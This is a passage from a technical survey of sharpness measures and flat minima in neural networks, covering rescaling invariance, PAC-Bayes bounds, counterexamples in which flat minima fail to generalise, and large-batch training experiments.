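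$$W(\phi+A\phi)=(W+WA)\phi .$$

Disturbing the activations in proportion to themselves has exactly the same effect as disturbing the weights in proportion to themselves. A network whose loss barely changes when its weights change in this way therefore also tolerates small changes in its inner representation of an image. Averaging over random matrices $A$ gives the measure

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

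where $w_s$ holds the weights that enter unit $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights of units $s$ and $s'$. Multiplying the weights entering a unit by a constant and dividing those leaving it by the same constant leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, as does rescaling whole layers. The measure covers one layer at a time, so a researcher must choose the layer.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, start from PAC-Bayes bounds, which give guarantees on the test error of networks with randomly perturbed weights. They normalise sharpness separately for each unit instead of each weight, which removes the known dependence on rescaling. Kwon and colleagues object that the method requires the gradient to be zero, and training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero.

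The Fisher-Rao norm goes furthest. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define it as

$$\|\theta\|_{\text{fr}}^2=\theta^\top G\,\theta=\mathbb E\big[(\theta^\top\nabla\ell)^2\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $G$, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$. The product $\theta^\top\nabla\ell$ is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage. In a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and no bias terms, making every weight 1% larger makes the output about $(L+1)$% larger, because there are $L+1$ layers of weights. Liang and colleagues use this to show that

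$$\|\theta\|_{\text{fr}}^2=(L+1)^2\,\mathbb E\left[\Big\langle\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f},f\Big\rangle^2\right],$$

where $f$ is the network's output. The weights no longer appear, so any two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same norm. The price is that the norm has stopped describing a neighbourhood of the minimum. It depends only on the outputs, the slope of the loss and the depth.

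Comparing the measures at the two minima of the two-weight loss shows which ones rescaling leaves unchanged. The table gives the Fisher-Rao norm under the assumption that the labels come from the model's predictions, in which case the squared norm equals $\theta^\top H\theta$.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 | none of these |
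| Worst-case sharpness, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.021 | 1.00 | none of these |
| Trace of the reweighted Hessian (adaptive) | 4 | 4 | any rescaling of single weights that preserves the function |
| Minimum sharpness | 4 | 4 | rescaling of layers |
| Relative flatness of the first layer | 2 | 2 | rescaling of layers and of the layer's units |
| Fisher-Rao norm, squared | 8 | 8 | any change of weights that preserves the function |

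Batch normalisation allows rescalings that need no compensation in the next layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* points out that multiplying a convolution's weights by 10 changes no output if the convolution feeds directly into batch normalisation. The same change divides that layer's part of the trace by 100. Since this can be repeated indefinitely, minimising the trace over all equivalent weights would make the layer's sharpness zero. Dinh and colleagues prove a similar result for weight normalisation, under which every minimum has both infinitely flat and infinitely sharp equivalents. In a typical ResNet block, one can also increase the learned scale factors of a batch normalisation layer and shrink the next convolution's weights to compensate. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that neither of these batch normalisation rescalings changes adaptive sharpness,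 since both only multiply individual weights by constants.

A sharpness measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still be a poor guide to test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, with $u$ and $v$ trained as separate weights. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, and with one particular scaling of small moves, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the $|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to the largest $|\beta_i|$. If each weight is instead moved in proportion to its own size, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the $\beta_i^2$. Rescaling $u$ and $v$ without changing $\beta$ affects none of the three measures, yet they rank the solutions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) differently. The first is flatter by the sum of absolute values (1 against 2), the second is flatter by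 the largest value (0.5 against 1), and they tie by the sum of squares. The sum of absolute values is a good guide to test error if the true coefficients are mostly zero, and the largest value is better if they are evenly spread. In an experiment with mostly zero coefficients, even the appropriate measure reached a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

### The scale of the logits

Scaling up the logits by enlarging the last layer's weights leaves every answer the same, but it changes the sharpness.

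With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the output margin. Its curvature (second derivative) with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability of the correct class. The curvature is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Multiplying the logits by five, which raises a margin of 2 to 10, therefore reduces the curvature by a factor of about 2,300 without changing any predictions.

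Adaptive sharpness still falls as the logits grow. If one weight $w$ multiplies an input of 1 to give the margin, the adaptive curvature is $w^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.42 at $w=2$ to 0.0045 at $w=10$, a factor of about 90. Training also lowers it, because the logits keep growing after the training error has reached zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this even for a linear model, whose adaptive sharpness continues to fall toward zero. A network may therefore look flat only because it trained for longer.

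This scaling changes the test loss but not the test error. The multiplication by five raises the loss on a test image with a margin of −2 from 2.13 to 10, and lowers the loss on a training image with a margin of 2 from 0.127 to 0.000045. The minimum becomes flatter while the gap in loss grows, so sharpness can correlate differently with the loss gap than with the error gap.

The remedy is logit normalisation, which Andriushchenko and colleagues take from Tsuzuku and colleagues. It divides the logits of each image by their standard deviation before computing the loss:

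$$\tilde z_i=\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(z_k-\bar z)^2}},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar z$ is the average logit. The cat picture with logits 4, 1 and 0 gets the normalised logits 2.35, 0.59 and 0, and a loss of 0.236. If the logits double to 8, 2 and 0, the normalised logits and the loss stay the same.

Normalisation also sets a lower bound on the loss, about 0.28 with ten classes, however confident the network is. Weights that minimise the ordinary loss need not minimise the normalised one, so the gradient of the normalised loss may be far from zero at those weights. At small radii, that gradient would then dominate worst-case sharpness.

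### Rényi sharpness

Another way to remove scale is to ignore the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues and measure only how unevenly they are spread. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of one layer's Hessian by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities. They then compute the negative Rényi entropy:

$$-H_\alpha=-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

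The order $\alpha$ controls how strongly the large eigenvalues affect the sharpness. For a layer with eigenvalues 1 and 1, the sharpness is −0.69 at any order. For eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02, which sum to the same trace, it is −0.18 at $\alpha=0.5$, so the uneven layer counts as sharper.

Rescaling a layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of its Hessian by the same constant, which cancels in the measure. This invariance is guaranteed only for each layer's Hessian taken separately, not for the Hessian of the full network, and rescaling individual units by different constants can change the result. The measure also departs from the usual idea of flatness. It scores a layer with eigenvalues 100 and 100 as flatter than one with 1.98 and 0.02, even though the same small change to the weights typically raises the loss far more in the first layer.

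The reported correlations are high. Zhang, Sun and Liu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, optimisers and amounts of weight decay, and compared each measure with the gap between test and training loss. Tau was between 0.59 and 0.78 for the individual layers and 0.48 for all layers together. It was −0.05 for the trace, −0.25 for the Fisher-Rao norm, and, for adaptive sharpness, 0.02 with a ball and 0.20 with a box. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, tau for the same architecture was between 0.51 and 0.89 for individual layers and −0.54 for the trace.

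These figures make the new measure look somewhat better than it is, because Zhang, Sun and Liu plotted the order $\alpha$ with the highest correlation for each layer, while the trace has no parameter to adjust. They did search over 13 radii for adaptive sharpness, and they offer a rule for choosing $\alpha$ from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, which agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Their value for adaptive sharpness is low, but Kwon and colleagues obtained 0.636 with a different residual network on the same images, so the correlation evidently depends heavily on which networks and training settings a researcher includes.

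### Fisher-geometric sharpness

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) aim for a measure that stays the same under every smooth change of variables. They propose $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$, the curvature $H$ of the loss relative to the Fisher matrix $G$, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to the weights. At a minimum, a change of variables alters $G$ and $H$ in the same way, so the effects cancel.

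The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, but in ReLU networks it is not. Rescaling the weights changes no prediction, so $G$ is zero along the rescaling direction, a problem Dinh and colleagues had already noted. In the two-weight example, $G$ is proportional to $H$ at every minimum and neither matrix is invertible. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $G$ and add a small constant to it. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant.

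They describe the measure as a reliable predictor of generalisation, but their results give it limited support. They report no rank correlations. For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates, sharpness fell with each increase in the rate, from 1,176,416 to 95,287. Test accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.7%, then fell to 74.8% and 60.9%. Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error, calculated from these figures, is −0.33, whereas a reliable predictor would give a positive value. Without the highest rate, at which they say training failed to converge, tau is 0.33, but from only three networks.

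The measure also adds little to the ordinary trace in these experiments. Across the SGD runs with different batch sizes, it was always about 430 to 500 times the trace, so both gave the same ranking within each dataset. The two disagreed when Ahmed and colleagues replaced SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The Adam network was flatter by the new measure but sharper by the trace, and its test accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.4% against 80.3% for SGD. Their theoretical bound on the generalisation gap does not support the measure either, because it has the sharpness in a denominator and so becomes smaller as sharpness increases, which is the reverse of what they say it shows.

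## Theoretical arguments that flat minima generalise, and their counterexamples

Two main theoretical arguments suggest that flat minima should generalise. The first is that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, and short descriptions leave less room for overfitting. The second is that its weights tolerate random noise, which PAC-Bayes theory uses to bound test error. Both arguments rely on assumptions besides flatness, such as small weights or a suitable kind of data, and the counterexamples violate those assumptions.

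### Flat minima have short descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, measure flatness by the largest box that fits around the trained weights. Weight $w_i$ may move by up to $\Delta_i$ in either direction, and the network's outputs on the training inputs must stay nearly the same everywhere in the box. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is then, up to a constant,

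$$B=-\sum_i\log_2\Delta_i .$$

The formula comes from a code for transmitting weights. The sender starts with the interval of values the weight could take, halves it, and writes 1 or 0 depending on which half contains the weight. The sender repeats this until the whole remaining interval lies within $\Delta_i$ of the weight. If the weight is between −8 and 8 and $\Delta_i=1$, four halvings are enough, because they leave an interval of length 1. If $\Delta_i=1/16$, the sender may need eight. Making the box 16 times narrower in every direction therefore adds four bits per weight.

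A counting argument shows why a short description protects against overfitting. There are at most $2^B$ descriptions of $B$ bits. If the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 were random, a given network would match them all with probability $10^{-50{,}000}$, or about $2^{-166{,}000}$, so the probability that any network with a $B$-bit description matches them is at most about $2^{B-166{,}000}$. If a network with a description much shorter than 166,000 bits fits the labels, it therefore almost certainly captures a real pattern in them.

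This is a demanding standard for a large network. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 weights, so it could use only about a tenth of a bit per weight. Most of its weights would have to matter so little that describing them takes no bits. The standard may still be attainable, since *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode the weights are counted.

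Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also give a Bayesian version of the argument. Randomly chosen weights are more likely to compute a function that many weight settings share, and around a flat minimum many neighbouring settings compute nearly the same function. If the functions that occur in the world have probabilities similar to those produced by random weights, a network at a flat minimum should be expected to generalise better than one at a sharp minimum that fits the training data equally well. The conclusion depends on this assumption. They note that if every target function were equally likely, no algorithm could be expected to do better than one that only reduces the training error.

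Rescaling the weights changes the bit count $B$, just as it changes the trace of the Hessian. Multiplying a layer of $n_1$ weights by $c$ and dividing the next layer's $n_2$ weights by $c$ changes $B$ by $(n_2-n_1)\log_2c$ bits.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the idea by training small networks to minimise $B$ together with the training error. One task was to separate two classes of points from 200 noisy examples, where the lowest possible test error was 9.27%. Over ten pairs of runs, the average test error was 1.22 percentage points above this minimum with ordinary training and 0.08 points above it with their method. The network had two inputs and 20 hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about deep convolutional networks.

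### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to weights with random noise added to them. Let $w$ be the trained weights, $\nu$ the noise, and $P$ a distribution over weights that someone fixed before seeing the training data. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, use the following form for a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

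$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\text{test}}(w+\nu)]\le\mathbb E_\nu[L(w+\nu)]+4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\mathrm{KL}(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)} .$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from $P$. It serves as the description length because it is the information needed to specify the noisy weights to someone who already knows $P$.

The simplest choice is to give each weight independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and to let $P$ be the same distribution centred on zero. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

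$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E_\nu\left[\frac{\|w+\nu\|^2-\|\nu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

since the cross term $2w\cdot\nu$ averages to zero. Adding and subtracting the training loss $L(w)$ then gives

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\text{test}}(w+\nu)]\le L(w)+S_{\text{avg}}(\sigma)+4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)} .$$

The middle term is average-case sharpness, and the last one depends on the size of the weights. More noise increases the sharpness and shrinks the last term. For small moves, the sharpness is $\frac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Ignoring the logarithm, the best choice of $\sigma$ makes the right-hand side

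$$L(w)+3\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|w\|^2}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Strictly, $\sigma$ must be chosen in advance, but trying a fixed list of values adds little to the logarithm. The trace appears only in a product with the squared length of the weights, so a network with half the trace and twice the squared length gets the same bound. For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues argue that sharpness alone cannot ensure generalisation and must be balanced with a norm.

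Their experiments partly support pairing sharpness with the KL term. They trained VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, and in some cases the networks trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness. When they plotted average-case sharpness against the KL term for many noise levels, the curves were clearly lower for true labels.

In another experiment, they trained VGG on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked this rise badly, and combining it with the norm tracked it better. The combined measure failed for fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, because it did not keep falling with test error as the networks grew beyond 128 hidden units.

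### What the bound does not guarantee

The bound limits the average test error of noisy copies of the network, while practitioners use the trained network itself. Foret and colleagues' bound for SAM applies to the trained weights, but, as Zhang, Sun and Liu set it out, it assumes that random noise does not lower the test loss on average. It also replaces average-case sharpness with worst-case sharpness and adds a term of roughly

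$$\sqrt{\frac kn\log\left(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of weights. For a million weights and 50,000 images, this term exceeds 1 unless the radius $\rho$ is more than four times the length of the whole weight vector. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained with SAM on CIFAR-10, they used radii of 0.05 and 0.1.

The Gaussian bound is also very loose. With 50,000 images, its last term is below 1 only if $\|w\|$ is less than about $79\sigma$. Noise on a million weights has a length of about $1{,}000\sigma$, so to meet this condition, a network of that size would have to keep a low training error under noise more than twelve times as long as its weight vector. Dziugaite and Roy got useful bounds for noisy networks by optimising the noise and $P$ numerically. Neyshabur and colleagues chose not to do this because the bound doesn't combine sharpness and KL tightly.

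Making the noise proportional to each weight, as in adaptive sharpness, does not solve the problem. If the standard deviation for weight $i$ is $\alpha|w_i|$, every weight contributes $1/(2\alpha^2)$ to the KL whatever its size, so the term becomes $k/(2\alpha^2)$ for every network with $k$ weights. A distribution $P$ with matching noise levels would also depend on the trained weights, which the theorem does not allow.

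Finally, a small bound implies a low test error for the noisy network, but a large bound implies nothing about it, so the bound can rank two networks wrongly. Cheng and colleagues point to two scores in Jiang and colleagues' experiments that combine sharpness with a norm. Kendall's tau, averaged over groups of networks that differed in one setting, was a modest 0.360 for the score with average-case sharpness and 0.398 for the one with worst-case sharpness. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same noise argument to derive bounds that involve margins.

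### A perfectly flat minimum that fails

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that flat minima can fail to generalise even when the loss is convex and so has no separate valleys. They use a strict definition of flatness, under which the loss must be exactly zero everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of the minimum.

In their example, each data point $z$ is a list of $2^n$ random bits, and the model has one weight for each bit plus an extra weight $w_0$. The loss on one data point is

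$$\frac12\left(\max\left\{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_iw_i^2+w_0^2}-\rho,\;0\right\}\right)^2 .$$

A weight affects the loss only on data points where its bit is 1. With $n$ training points and $2^n$ bits, there is a 63% chance that some bit is 0 in all the training points. In that case, setting the weight for that bit to 1 and all the others to 0 gives zero training loss, as does every weight vector within $\rho$ of this one. But the bit is 1 in half of all new data points, so the average test loss is $(1-\rho)^2/4$, half the largest loss that a weight vector of length 1 can have on any data point. Setting $w_0=\rho$ and the other weights to 0 gives a sharp minimum, since increasing $w_0$ by any $\delta>0$ raises the loss by $\delta^2/2$, but its test loss is zero.

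The "sharp" minimum in this example lies on the edge of a flat region whose centre, where all weights are zero, also generalises perfectly. The example therefore shows that a flat minimum can fail to generalise, but not that sharp minima are better in general.

The counterexample is also consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which requires the loss to stay low when noise is added to every weight at once. With $2^n$ weights, noise of total length $\rho$ has a standard deviation of $\rho/2^{n/2}$ per weight. The norm term $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is then at least $2^n/(2\rho^2)$, which is far larger than $n$. The minimum is flat by the worst-case sharpness measure, but far too sensitive to random noise for the bound to be useful.

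Methods that look for flat minima can fail in the same way. SA-GD, as Schliserman and colleagues call it, follows the gradient at the worst point within a radius $r$ of the current weights. In their construction with $r>\rho$, each step moves the weights by $\eta(r-\rho)$ in a new direction that the training data do not constrain. The steps are at right angles to each other, so after $T$ of them the squared distance is $\eta^2(r-\rho)^2T$. The test loss is at least proportional to this, even though SA-GD ends at a flat minimum. SAM, which approximates the worst point with a single step, can also end with a high test loss, and in another example it does not reach the flat minimum. Ordinary gradient descent reaches a test loss of order $1/n$ in this setting.

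These are worst-case constructions, with loss functions and step sizes chosen to produce poor results, and the number of weights they need grows exponentially with the number of training images. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the first construction would need more than $2^{50{,}000}$ weights. Deep convolutional networks also have non-convex losses.

### Memorising networks can be as flat as any

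Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a more realistic counterexample in two-layer ReLU networks. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two, $y=x_1x_2$. They train with squared error and measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

At a perfect fit, the trace has a simple form:

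$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ its weights. Suppose each hidden unit has a bias, a trainable constant added before the ReLU. If an input activates a hidden unit to the level $a$, and the unit's output weight is $v$, then the unit contributes $v^2(d+1)+a^2$ to the squared gradient. This is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}\,|va|$. The products $va$ over all active units must add up to the label, which is +1 or −1, so the squared gradient for each example is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$. The trace is therefore at least $4\sqrt{d+1}$, or about 22.3 for $d=30$.

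Two different networks reach this minimum. The first has four hidden units of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(r(\pm x_1\pm x_2-1))$, with $r=(d+1)^{1/4}$. Exactly one of them is active for each input, and its output weight is $+1/r$ or $-1/r$, whichever gives the correct label, so the network is correct on every input. The second has one hidden unit for each training example. The inputs are corners of a hypercube, so a unit with a bias can separate any one of them from all the others. Each unit responds only to its own training example, so the network outputs the correct label for the training examples and zero for everything else, and does not generalise. Both networks have one active unit per training example and are as flat as a perfect fit can be.

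Without biases, such memorisation is impossible. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ is active for exactly one of $x$ and $-x$ unless $w\cdot x=0$, so it can't single out one corner. Wen and colleagues prove that every flattest perfect fit then generalises, with a test loss of at most about $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that minimising the trace keeps the weights small, which again links flatness to a norm.

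They also trained networks with $d=30$ and 100 examples, using SAM with a batch size of 1. The table compares the theory with these runs for four versions of the network. The normalised versions are simplified and do not subtract the mean. Layer normalisation, unlike batch normalisation, rescales the activations of each example separately.

| Two-layer network | Does every flattest minimum generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
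|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalisation | yes, for certain training sets | yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The batch-normalised network trained with SAM learned to rely on the first two inputs. The first-layer weights for each of these had a norm of about 42, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input. The layer-normalised network is the most surprising, because flat memorising solutions exist there too but SAM did not reach them. Something other than low sharpness must have steered training, and Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

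Wen and colleagues prove that flat memorising solutions also exist in fully connected networks of any depth with biases, provided that no training input lies within the region spanned by the others. Their proof does not cover convolutional layers, which apply the same filter to every part of every image, making it harder to dedicate a unit to one image. Their version of batch normalisation also leaves out the usual subtraction of the mean. Their results still suggest that, in convolutional networks too, a small change in architecture can decide whether flatness is enough for generalisation.

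### Flatness in high dimensions

The memorising units also appear in a theorem about the minima that gradient descent can reach. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the displacement does not grow as long as $\lambda\le2/\eta$. A minimum is called stable if its largest Hessian eigenvalue satisfies this condition, so at a higher learning rate only flatter minima are stable.

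Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study such minima in two-layer ReLU networks with squared error. If hidden unit $k$ has input weights $w_k$ and output weight $v_k$, and all inputs lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, they prove that

$$\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}}2-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2L} .$$

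Without the factors $g_k$, the left side would be an ordinary measure of the size of the weights, and flatness would directly limit it. But $g_k$ is close to zero if nearly all the training examples lie on one side of the unit's activation boundary, so the unit can then have very large weights without making the minimum sharp. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, $g_k$ is roughly $(1-t)^{d+2}$, where $t$ is the boundary's distance from the centre and $d$ is the input dimension. At $t=0.5$ this is 1/8 in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten.

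Flat minima therefore generalise, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the input dimension grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove that the largest generalisation gap among stable networks shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, but no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for the worst data distributions. Even at the faster rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions, and more than $2^{1{,}500}$ times as many in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the gap shrinks at about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

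Liang, Qiao and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in a simulation. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At a learning rate of 0.9, each hidden unit ended up active on at most 10% of the examples while keeping large weights, and the mean squared error was 1.105. At a learning rate of 0.01 with weight decay, all the units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness, because the learning rate and the weight decay both changed, but it shows that gradient descent can find the kind of poorly generalising solution that the theorem describes.

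Images are not spread evenly over a ball, and the distribution of the data strongly affects the guarantee. A sequel, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025), proves that if the inputs lie on a collection of $m$-dimensional balls within the input space, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on $m$ instead of the number of pixels. The guarantee weakens as more of the data move towards the surface of a sphere. When all of them lie on the surface, some networks fit the training data perfectly and still satisfy the flatness condition.

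Liang, Cloninger and colleagues explain both results by how easily ReLU units can cut the data into small groups. If every cut leaves many examples on both sides, flatness forces the units to capture patterns that many examples share. This is a plausible reason why flatness might help on natural images, which are far more structured than random points. But even if the images had only 20 relevant dimensions, halving this bound would take about 18 trillion ($2^{44}$) times as many examples. The theorems also cover only two-layer networks without convolutional filters, trained with squared error.

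*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) considers another kind of structure, in which the label depends on only one or a few directions in the input space. Its experiments compare flatness with test loss in two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units, trained on 500 examples with 100 inputs each. The results should not hold when the number of relevant directions grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The theory also requires the activation function to suit the labels. For instance, a ReLU does not suit a label that grows with the square of its input, because a ReLU grows linearly.

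### Which sharpness measure is right depends on the data

The linear model of Andriushchenko and colleagues with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, in which average-case and worst-case sharpness favour different solutions, is called a diagonal linear network. It is simple enough to derive both measures by hand. Let the loss be half the squared error,

$$L=\tfrac12\|X(u\odot v)-y\|^2 ,$$

where each row of $X$ is a training example. Assume that the columns of $X$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. At a perfect fit, the Hessian then splits into a separate block for each coefficient:

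$$H_i=\begin{pmatrix}v_i^2&u_iv_i\\u_iv_i&u_i^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with eigenvalues }0\text{ and }u_i^2+v_i^2 .$$

The trace is the sum of the $u_i^2+v_i^2$, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest of them. Both change if one rescales $u_i$ and $v_i$ without changing $\beta_i$.

To remove this dependence, Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale the allowed moves. If $u_i$ moves in proportion to $\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}$ and $v_i$ in proportion to $\sqrt{|v_i|/|u_i|}$, the block becomes

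$$\tilde H_i=\begin{pmatrix}|\beta_i|&\beta_i\\\beta_i&|\beta_i|\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with eigenvalues }0\text{ and }2|\beta_i| .$$

For $u_i=4$ and $v_i=1$, for example, the diagonal entries 1 and 16 both become 4, which is $|\beta_i|$. Using the formulas for small moves, the two kinds of sharpness are

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\sigma^2\sum_i|\beta_i|,\qquad S_{\max}=\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i| .$$

The sum in the first formula is the $\ell_1$ norm. Which of the two better predicts test error depends on whether most of the true coefficients are zero, and this can't be determined from the geometry of the loss.

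Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 200 such networks, each with 200 coefficients, 90% of which had a true value of zero. They varied the learning rate and the initial weights and trained every network to a loss of $10^{-5}$. The trace of the rescaled Hessian closely followed the $\ell_1$ norm and predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace did. The rescaled Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue could be negatively correlated, so that networks that were flatter on average were sharper in the worst case.

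The derivation is limited by its assumption that the columns of $X$ are orthogonal, which requires at least as many examples as coefficients. Only one $\beta$ then fits the data perfectly, so there are no other perfect fits to compare it with by sharpness. With fewer examples, the formula for average-case sharpness still holds as long as the columns have length one, but the formula for worst-case sharpness fails because the largest eigenvalue also depends on how the columns overlap.

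In this model, someone who knows that most true coefficients are zero can choose the right measure in advance. A deep convolutional network has no such list of coefficients, and researchers do not know which property of its function corresponds to the $\ell_1$ norm for natural images. They therefore cannot yet use theory to choose which kind of sharpness to measure.

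## How batch size and learning rate affect sharpness

Small batches and high learning rates usually lead to flatter minima, and often to better test accuracy. Much of the evidence for flatness as an explanation of generalisation comes from experiments with these two settings, starting with Keskar and colleagues' comparison of small and large batches.

### The large-batch experiment

Keskar and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a modified AlexNet with two convolutional layers and a modified VGG with thirteen. They used the Adam optimiser with batches of either 256 images or 5,000, a tenth of the training set, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Every network reached a training accuracy above 99%. The table gives averages over five random starting points. Sharpness is their measure $\phi$, the largest increase in loss within a small box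 around the weights, with $\epsilon=0.001$.

| Network | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, batch 5,000 | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, batch 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

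Large batches lowered test accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and made the minima 9 to 107 times as sharp. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, because test accuracy did not peak and then decline.

Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large-batch training settles in a minimum near its starting point. Consistent with this, the small-batch weights ended up 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as the large-batch weights. They also trained a network with small batches for up to 100 epochs before switching to large ones. Switching early led to the sharp minimum and poor accuracy typical of large-batch training, but switching after enough small-batch epochs led to a flat minimum and good accuracy.

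Some of their results fit the flatness explanation less well. With large batches, the VGG network on CIFAR-10 became the sharpest of the four, yet it lost the least accuracy. When they added data augmentation, the large-batch VGG networks matched or beat the small-batch ones, at 90.26% against 89.82% on CIFAR-10 and 65.88% against 63.05% on CIFAR-100, although their sharpness was still 469 and 271. The measure may also exaggerate the difference between batch sizes. These networks use batch normalisation, so if the small-batch weights grew larger as they travelled further, the small-batch minima would look flatter for that reason alone.

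### Recovering the lost accuracy

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large batches do worse mainly because they allow fewer updates. One epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates with batches of 128 but only 12 with batches of 4,096. They trained networks with the larger batches and added three remedies one at a time:

- a higher learning rate. The random part of an update has a covariance proportional to $\eta^2/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ the batch size, so they raised $\eta$ by a factor of $\sqrt{4096/128}\approx5.7$ to keep it constant.
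- "ghost" batch normalisation, which computes the normalising averages over groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch.
- more epochs, so that the number of updates matched small-batch training.

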